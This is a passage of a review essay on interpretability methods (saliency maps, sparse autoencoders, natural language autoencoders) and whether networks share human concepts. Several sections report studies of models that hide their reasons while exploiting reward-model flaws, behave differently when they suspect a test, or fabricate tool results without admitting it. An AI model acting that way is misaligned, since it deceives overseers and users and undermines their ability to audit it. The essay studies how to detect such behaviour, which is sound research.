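Ilyas and colleagues warned that explanation priors hide predictive features, citing both feature visualisation and SmoothGrad. They concluded that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful. They suggest changing the training. In their mathematical model, adversarial training brings the gradient closer to the direction that separates the classes, which would make even an unsmoothed saliency map easier to read.

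The general conclusion goes too far if many non-robust features are nameable details such as nose texture, as Springer and colleagues suggest. Ilyas and colleagues also infer the point about priors from their theory, not from tests of these tools. The narrower claim is hard to dispute, since a prior against fine detail will suppress fine detail whether or not the network relies on it.

Later tests showed that a good-looking explanation could depend very little on what the model had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, and separately trained networks on randomised labels. A map that describes what a network has learned should change in both cases. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights broad regions, passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient,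 failed, although Smilkov and colleagues had found that it gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) shows that feature visualisations can be manipulated. The team added a small circuit to a network that detects whether an input is a photograph or a visualisation being generated. This let them make a unit's visualisation show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs barely changed. Few people would alter a network this way, so the team also tested an unaltered one. In the first two thirds of its layers, the activations produced by photographs of a class were no more similar to those produced by the class's visualisation than to those produced by photographs of other classes. The similarity to the visualisation rose only in the last third.

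Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least doesn't reveal how it responds to other inputs, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. They still recommend using feature visualisation alongside real examples to explore a network, but not to confirm what a unit does.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool Gorton and Lewis used to measure superposition, rebuilds an activation from a few entries in a learned dictionary. Each entry j has a direction dⱼ. For an activation x, an encoder computes a strength zⱼ for every entry, and most strengths are zero. The reconstruction is

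x̂ = b + Σ zⱼ dⱼ

where b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first part measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activation, and the second penalises active entries. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the strongest entries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model whose activations each contain 2,304 numbers. Their dictionaries had 73,728 entries, of which about 160 were typically active for each word or piece of a word.

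The loss doesn't refer to words or concepts, so an SAE could have an entry for a pattern that nobody can name. SAEs are therefore much less restricted than TCAV or Network Dissection. But the penalty still affects which patterns get an entry. Suppose a feature has strength a and its direction is perpendicular to all the others. The loss is lowest when the SAE records the strength as a − λ/2, or as zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the SAE records a strength of 1.0 as 0.8 and a strength of 0.1 as zero.

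The penalty also applies every time an entry is active. An entry for speckle would incur it on nearly every photograph, because almost every cap has some speckle, while an entry for "ring on the stem" would incur it only when there is a ring. The loss therefore favours properties that are usually absent. These are probably easier to name than quantities that vary continuously, though many rare patterns have no name either.

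### How an entry gets a label

With tens of thousands of entries, people can't label a dictionary by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Korznikov and colleagues used a standard procedure:

1. Find up to 15 passages of text in which the entry is most active.
2. Ask a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, to describe concisely what they have in common, for example "sentiment terms".
3. Give the description to a separate copy of the model, along with 100 passages. Half of them activate the entry, at varying strengths, and the rest are random passages that don't.
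4. Ask it which passages activate the entry. The interpretability score is the share it gets right, so guessing scores about 0.5.

No label covers what the SAE fails to reconstruct, which for the fully trained SAEs was about 15% of the variation in Gemma's activations. The toy network from Lampinen and colleagues showed that even a small share of the variation can matter.

An entry's 15 strongest examples may not represent the rest, so describing the entry from them has a weakness similar to the one Geirhos and colleagues proved for visualisations. The strongest examples may also lack counterexamples. Suppose an SAE for the mushroom classifier has an entry for speckle, and 95% of strongly speckled caps are red. The chance that all 15 of the top examples are red is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. If they are all red, even a careful labeller would see no evidence against the label "red cap".

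Asking a language model for a concise summary of the core concept encourages it to use a familiar phrase. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note that these summaries are often too broad and depend heavily on the prompt and on which model writes them. They list as an open question whether the models favour simple concepts, such as city names, over relations, such as subject-verb agreement.

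A false label can score higher than a true one. Suppose 95% of the caps that activate the speckle entry are red, and 5% of the other caps are. A judge given the label "red cap" will be right 95% of the time. The accurate label is the speckle formula, but a judge who can't calculate it by looking will do little better than guessing, so it scores about 50%. Random passages make the test easier still, because they seldom include close alternatives such as smooth red caps.

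The score offers some protection, because if an unnamed pattern doesn't correlate with anything familiar, every short label will score low and readers can see that the labels are poor. Feldhus and Kopf report that in the first large project of this kind, which labelled all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more on a related scale with a maximum of 1. The score is most misleading when an unnamed pattern correlates with something that has a name, as speckle does with redness. People who keep low-scoring labels risk substitution, but if they drop them, the explanation omits those parts of the network.

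### Labels for random dictionaries

High scores might show that an SAE has found the features a network uses. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines that had the same size and training data as a normal SAE, but with one part random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change. Training can adjust only when each entry is active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and can move, but each must stay close to its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).
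- **Frozen encoder:** each entry responds to a random direction in the activation. Training can adjust the threshold and the dictionary directions, but not what the entry responds to.

They compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs on the interpretability score and several other measures, including sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing finds the single entry that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it does so. Causal editing copies values from one word's entries into another's, such as from "Tokyo" into "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

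The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. (The paper's main text gives 0.88.) The best baseline scored 0.69 for sparse probing, compared with the SAE's 0.72, and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.72. The full results for one type of SAE show that these baseline scores come from different baselines.

| | Variation explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
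|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure. Across two language models and several versions of each baseline, the trained SAEs were significantly better at sparse probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and at causal editing in 20 of 30. They also explained more of the variation in all 30.

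The interpretability result is less damaging than it looks. A label describes when an entry is active, which the encoder determines. In both decoder baselines the encoder trained normally, so it could still learn to respond to recognisable things. The relevant baseline is the frozen encoder, where only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7.

Training can also move the soft-frozen dictionary's directions partway toward features. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the maximum similarity with a perpendicular feature to about 0.31. Sparse probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68, so precise dictionary directions don't seem to matter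 much for these scores.

The frozen encoder still gives some support to the worry about names. Nobody chose its directions because the network uses them, yet nearly a third received labels that worked fairly well. Olah and colleagues had similarly noticed that random directions in image networks often seemed interpretable, though less often than single neurons did. Such a label may correctly describe when a direction is active without showing that the network uses the pattern as a unit or relies on it. Inferring that it does would repeat the false attribution in the mushroom table.

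Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. This is a consistent bias towards common features, but not necessarily towards nameable ones, since a rare feature may well have a name. The artificial features also occurred independently of each other, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

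### Whether the scores are reliable and useful

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines the scores in SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. Two scores failed basic checks. One of them, which measures how well removing entries corrects a deliberately biased classifier, ranked a perfect artificial SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

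When Chanin repeated the interpretability test on the same SAE, a difference of more than about 0.016 in the score was unlikely to be chance. By that standard, the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is small but probably real. The 0.03 gap in sparse probing is within that test's noise of about 0.035. These thresholds come from a different SAE and don't include the variation between training runs, so they are only a rough guide. When Chanin compared similar SAEs across several training runs, the interpretability score didn't reliably distinguish them.

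Repeatability also doesn't show that labels are correct. Chanin checked other scores on artificial activations whose true features were known. This check couldn't cover the score for labels, which bears most directly on naming, because labeling requires real text and nobody knows the true features of a real language model.

Another test of the interpretability score is whether it predicts anything useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's interpretability score with how well it could steer its model. To steer with an entry for "cake", they added the entry's direction to the model's activations while the model wrote. A language model then rated whether the text involved the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

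SAEs with more interpretable entries were slightly better for steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering. When Wang and colleagues selected entries by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-word predictions, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared among those entries.

This suggests that choosing entries for their clear labels is a poor way to find those with the strongest effects on a model. However, the judge in the steering test looks for a named concept in the text, so an entry with a large effect that nobody can describe would get a low rating. The study therefore can't show how many such entries there are.

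### The case for SAEs

Steering also provides evidence in favour of SAEs. Wang and colleagues cite work by Arad and colleagues, who found that SAEs steer well when researchers choose entries by their effect on the output. Wang and colleagues' own selection method improved the steering score by a further 53% on average. So some entries affect what a model writes, rather than only reflecting patterns in the text that activates them. But strong artificial steering shows only that a model can respond to a direction, not that it relies on the labelled concept in normal use. The direction may also include speckle, as with TCAV's "red cap" vector.

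Korznikov and colleagues also let the probe use five entries, because an SAE may represent a concept through a group of entries, in which case tests of single entries would underrate it. The trained SAEs then outperformed the best baseline by between 3% and 8%. Korznikov and colleagues consider this advantage too small to defend SAEs on these grounds, and point out that researchers usually label and steer with entries one at a time.

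The case for SAEs is stronger for discovery than for detecting concepts or steering, where Chanin cites studies in which simpler methods beat them. Many of those methods need labelled examples, so they work only for concepts that somebody has already thought of. SAEs don't need labelled examples, and early SAEs produced entries for DNA sequences and legal terms that nobody had specified in advance. Those concepts already had names, but an SAE could also find a pattern that has no name. Discoveries still need checking, because work that Chanin cites found that only about 30% of entries recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start.

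A dictionary entry without a good label still has a direction, inputs that activate it and effects that researchers can measure. They could report that "entry 4,102 raises the score for 'poisonous'" without naming the entry. This would avoid the substitution that the third premise predicts, but only if they keep entries with poor labels. Filtering a dictionary by interpretability score will tend to remove the entries most likely to represent something people have no word for.

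## Explanations written by a language model

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary, and a language model then labels the entries. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a language model describes the whole activation in ordinary sentences, without a dictionary. Sentences can express more than short labels, so an NLA could in principle describe the mushroom classifier's speckle as "brightness that changes sharply between neighbouring points, all over the cap", which is on no list of concepts. Whether it would do so depends on what its training rewards.

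### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser takes in one activation, h, at a point where the model would normally take in a word. It then writes four or five short passages about it.
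- The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces ĥ, an estimate of the original activation.

Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ leaves an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor leaves 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction. The verbaliser learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to better reconstructions.

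The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. In some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The readability comes from a first training stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Claude never sees the activations, so its summaries are guesses. This stage gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to what it learned in the first stage.

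The mushroom classifier shows how a misleading text can score well. In the earlier calculation, one layer held only the cap colour s and the speckle u, with a correlation of 0.9. If the text correctly states whether the cap is red, the reconstructor can recover s exactly and use it to estimate u, capturing 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in speckle. The FVE is then (1 + 0.81)/2, or about 0.91, although the text never mentions the speckle, which matters most to the model. Adding an accurate account of the speckle would raise the score to 1, so training gives a small reward for including it, but only if the reconstructor can turn that account back into a number.

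An NLA also always produces text, whereas Network Dissection left most neurons without a label. If part of an activation has no good description, the text will either omit that part or describe something else in its place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) may be unable to describe the trigger.

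### Activation oracles

An activation oracle, a supervised relative of the NLA, is a language model that takes in an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers the question. It is trained on activations paired with questions whose answers researchers already know from the text. This limits training to things that people can ask about and check, whereas an NLA can learn from any activation.

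An oracle can also base a false answer on the question itself. In oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a false story about memorable brand names. If someone asks whether a model represents a user as Russian, the oracle can guess a sensible answer without using the activation. An NLA receives no such question, so an unexpected mention of Russian in its output is better evidence.

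### Editing the text to change the model

The most direct evidence for NLAs comes from interventions. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The NLA text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at that point. The model ended the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time.

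That difference might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The user asked for an odd number, but the model almost always gave an even one. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became much more common. The team takes this as evidence that the text captured one of the model's beliefs. However, the result was fragile and didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

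Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation affected the choice but dispute the word "belief". The added difference may have worked like an extra instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. A belief, a stored instruction and a tendency towards certain outputs would all respond to the edit in the same way.

### Detecting awareness of a test

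AI developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 texts referred to a test. They then varied the conditions in three ways:

- They compared tests with real use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 26% for a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% for conversations with real users.
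- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being under test. The measure rose and fell accordingly.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in each, although several of the changes were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state which tracks artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. If so, "the model suspects a test" would be a substitute for a less interesting feature, as "red cap" is for speckle. Formatting is a weaker explanation of the second manipulation, where the direction came from comparing two similar prompts, only one of which said the model was being tested. But adding that direction may just have put the topic of testing into the activation, which the NLA then mentioned. Together, the three results show that the measure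 tracks something about tests. They don't show that the model suspects it is being tested, or how often it does. On a test involving blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than could be flagged from the model's own words.

### Finding a planted objective

The auditing results are the best evidence that NLAs can be more useful than SAEs. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model first learned about these flaws from synthetic documents describing an invented Oxford study, then learned to act on them while hiding its reasons. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models prefer this. An AI agent had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits.

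Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had an NLA, and in under 3% when they didn't. SAEs did not reliably help. They turned up entries for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA text sometimes named the Oxford study, even though the NLA's training data didn't mention it. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it already had some knowledge of the study in its weights.

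This is a success, but the concept was easy to name. The model had learned its objective from English documents that spelled it out, so a good English description was bound to exist. The result also depended on the layer, as explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer included specific habits but not reward models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) add in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that planted objectives are unusually easy to spot, because they appear in the tool's output but not in the prompt.

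### False claims about the input

NLA texts contain many false statements about what the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in texts from the Opus 4.6 NLA. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about specific details. Most false claims were near misses. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. True claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring points in the passage, so the team recommends looking for repeated themes rather than trusting individual statements.

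The NLAs that the team released for other companies' open models did worse when Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the input, though this standard is stricter, since an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. The texts were still informative enough that another language model, given only the NLA text, picked the true continuation of the input from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

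One of their examples suggests how both can be true. The input gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA text included "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but they indicate to the reconstructor that the passage is about someone's real name, and two of the surnames sound similar to Grizzell.

It is less clear whether more training reduces false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. They therefore expected false claims to become rarer during training, but the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that as reconstruction improved, the texts became more informative, but unsupported claims also became more common. They slowed this increase by rewarding the text for narrowing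 down the whole range of activations it could describe, instead of for one best estimate. The new reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

### Starting from false statements

If the loss doesn't require truth, an NLA that starts with false statements might score as well as one that starts with true ones. Zhang and Turner tested this in a 2026 experiment that Lek and colleagues cite. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, using the Anthropic team's released code and changing only the summaries for the first stage. In one version, they had Claude write false statements related to the text. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the claims in the resulting NLA texts against the input.

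| | Ordinary summaries | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The version that started with false statements almost caught up with the ordinary version on reconstruction, but the judge still rated 99.3% of its claims implausible, here meaning false about the text. Training made its claims slightly more accurate and the ordinary version's claims much less accurate.

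The main training did remove some of what the first stage added. In another version, Zhang and Turner ended each of Claude's summaries with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The NLA stopped writing it within 100 rounds. When Claude instead included a love of Carthage in its descriptions, mentions fell to 9% of texts after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. The verbaliser has limited space, and words that don't help rebuild the activation waste it. So training seems to remove additions unrelated to the input, but not false statements that vary with it.

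Zhang and Turner propose two reasons why reconstruction from false texts can work so well. One is that a small amount of true content is enough for much of the reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the input correctly, and the passage about that word matters most to the reconstructor. An NLA whose first stage used only that final passage reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the false claims follow a pattern. If texts about exercise always lead to false claims about exercise books, the reconstructor can learn to infer exercise from exercise books.

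*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studied a different NLA, using a separate model to reword its texts while keeping their meaning. The reconstruction hardly changed, so the two halves of that NLA were not using a private code that depended on exact wording. But this doesn't rule out the second reason, because a pattern in the content of false claims would survive rewording.

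Denamganaï also tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish true descriptions from false ones. It ranked the true description of an activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the true description above a fluent alternative with one false claim only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. A good reconstruction therefore shows that a text fits its own activation better than another activation, but individual claims in the text may still be false.

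The experiment by Zhang and Turner was limited to one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, where the Anthropic team had used 100,000. Their ordinary NLA was also far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the low percentages may not carry over to larger models. However, the Opus 4.6 NLA was more accurate despite having a lower FVE (0.61), which is further evidence that FVE doesn't measure truth. Nobody would deliberately start a working NLA on falsehoods, but the experiment matters because the score would hardly have helped anyone detect it if somebody had.

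### Claims about what the model is thinking

The false claims so far have been about the input, so anyone with the transcript can check them. But a reader can't tell from a transcript whether a model "is deciding to soften bad news", and such claims about the model's reasoning are the main reason to use an NLA on a model whose behaviour is hard to explain. Anthropic acknowledges that these claims could contain the same errors, which would be harder to catch.

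Šekrst and Geld explain why the reconstruction score offers little help. They imagine a text with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. If so, researchers could delete the second, or replace it with a false one whose wording points to a similar activation, and the score would barely change.

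The available error rates don't apply to claims about reasoning either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their analysis of false claims covers only claims about the input, and Denamganaï's test has the same restriction. Claims about reasoning could be more accurate than claims about names and details because they are usually broader, or less accurate because nothing corrects them.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to make NLAs more truthful by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. Claims about the input became more accurate. But the judge's instructions assign no reward or penalty to claims that nobody can check, including those about the model's inner state. When the team applied this reward throughout training, the texts made fewer false claims mainly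 by becoming vague.

Researchers can sometimes check a claim about reasoning by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to report the result of a sum from a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was using that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. The texts also mentioned deception, but only where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive, though someone who read only the text from that point might well have concluded the opposite.

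### Whether unfamiliar computation becomes a human motive

A verbaliser learned to write from human text, in which behaviour usually has a motive. If a computation resembles nothing people do, the verbaliser might describe it using the nearest familiar motive, such as wanting to deceive. This would be the substitution the third premise predicts, with "deception" playing the role of "red cap".

The first training stage doesn't obviously encourage explanations that name motives. Claude's instructions list grammar, genre, style and logical structure as things to describe, but not motives. The Anthropic team also used mainly ordinary text and few chat transcripts, partly so that Claude would not be guessing at an AI assistant's thoughts, though they say they didn't study the resulting biases carefully. The Carthage results suggest that training would remove a motive that appeared in every explanation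 regardless of the activation. But a motive that appears only with certain activations could help the reconstructor, so it might survive training even if it is wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether NLA texts help identify the causes of a model's behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use, edited the prompts, and recorded which edits changed the behaviour. A second language model, the predictor, then saw a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The table shows how well three predictors separated edits that changed Gemma-3-27B's behaviour from edits that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

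| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The NLA texts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed, so Gemini had to infer it.

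One case comes close to the feared substitution of a sensible human reason for a mechanical one. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The NLA texts described giving examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. In fact, Gemma had copied "xqc" from the prompt, where it was the default value for an unrelated tool. When the researchers changed that value, the behaviour disappeared. The predictor was partly responsible for the error, and a lack of vocabulary can't explain it, because the true cause was easy to put into words.

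In another case, the NLA texts correctly pointed to the cause of a mistake. Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the texts repeated that phrase at every point. This suggested a memorised association that didn't depend on the surrounding code, and an edit to the prompt confirmed it. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show which outcome is more common.

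Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four behaviours that the Anthropic team had explained with NLAs. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at its cause. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The published explanations may still be right, but they are weak evidence that NLAs can reveal causes nobody would have thought of.

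Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence that NLA texts contain more than a model's stock answers. They prompted Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. It did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original document, with nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question. The activations therefore held information that was missing from the model's direct answers. However, all three attributes are human categories that the researchers chose in advance.

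Their closest test of a motive used clerical tasks that Qwen3-8B could not complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases where the model reliably made up a result and didn't admit it. The NLA texts sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", and when the model had made nothing up, a judge flagged only about 1% of texts as reporting fabrication. The results varied a lot between training runs. Such phrases describe the records as fake but don't explain why the model wrote them, so an NLA could pass this test and still be wrong about whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

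## Whether networks come to share human categories

Describing a network in everyday words does little harm if the network's own categories are close to everyday ones. Some researchers expect the two to grow closer as networks improve, because all capable systems have to model the same world. If they are right, mainly weak or narrow networks would often rely on features that people have no names for. However, most of the evidence is about whether networks become similar to each other, not whether they become similar to people.

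### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It combines three claims:

- Most details of a physical system have no effect far away, so a short summary is enough to predict what happens there. To know how hard a gas will push on a piston, you need its temperature and density, not the position of every molecule.
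- Many different kinds of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries.
- People's everyday concepts are mostly summaries of this kind.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) made this more precise in *Natural Latents*. They call a summary of several observations natural if someone who knows it learns nothing more about one observation from the others, and someone missing any one observation could still work out the summary. They prove that when two observers make the same predictions, a natural summary in one observer's model is a function of the variables in the other's, provided those variables also account for how the observations are related.

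The mushroom classifier's speckle roughly meets both conditions. If a cap is divided into 20 patches, any 19 give nearly the same average speckle as all 20. Once the average is known, knowing one patch's speckle helps little in predicting another's. So the hypothesis predicts that many networks will learn the speckle, although people have no word for it. Networks could therefore converge on something that isn't a human category. Non-robust features may be a real example, since networks with different architectures can learn from the same patterns that people can't see.

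### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. To compare a vision network with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair i, they found the k pictures whose activations were closest to the picture's, and the k captions whose activations were closest to the caption's. The score is the average overlap,

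score = (1/n) × Σ (number of pairs on both lists for pair i) / k

where n is the number of pairs. With k = 10, two shared neighbours out of ten give a pair 0.2. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks also had representations more similar to one another's. They suggest that this happens because each extra task rules out some ways of representing the data, larger networks are better at finding the best of those that remain, and training favours simple solutions.

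They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Some training methods make the similarity of two items a and b approach

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the chance that they occur close together. If each occurs 10% of the time and they occur together 2% of the time, this is log 2. The result is the same for pictures and sentences because it depends only on the events. Real data breaks the one-to-one assumption, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

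In one example from Huh and colleagues, language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human perception does. But the highest agreement between vision and language models was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

### How much of the convergence survived

Part of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity measures give wide networks higher scores even when their activations are unrelated. Deep networks also benefit because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recalculated the scores and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled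 ones. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that uses the similarities between all items, but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) extend this beyond close neighbours. They connected all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links and counted how many links two networks shared. More capable networks shared more links, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

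A larger sample makes the agreement look much weaker. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision network and a language model on up to 15 million pairs. The score for ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008. A small sample may contain only a few other cars, so a car's nearest neighbours in both networks are those same cars. In a large sample, its nearest neighbour in the vision network can be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make. The paper concludes that the networks share broad categories but organise the items within them differently.

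*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall in agreement between vision and language networks is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours are a much smaller fraction of a larger sample. Koepke and colleagues also found that the score held steady when the number of neighbours grew with the sample. But pairs of vision networks kept agreeing on their ten nearest neighbours as the sample grew, so scale alone doesn't explain the fall.

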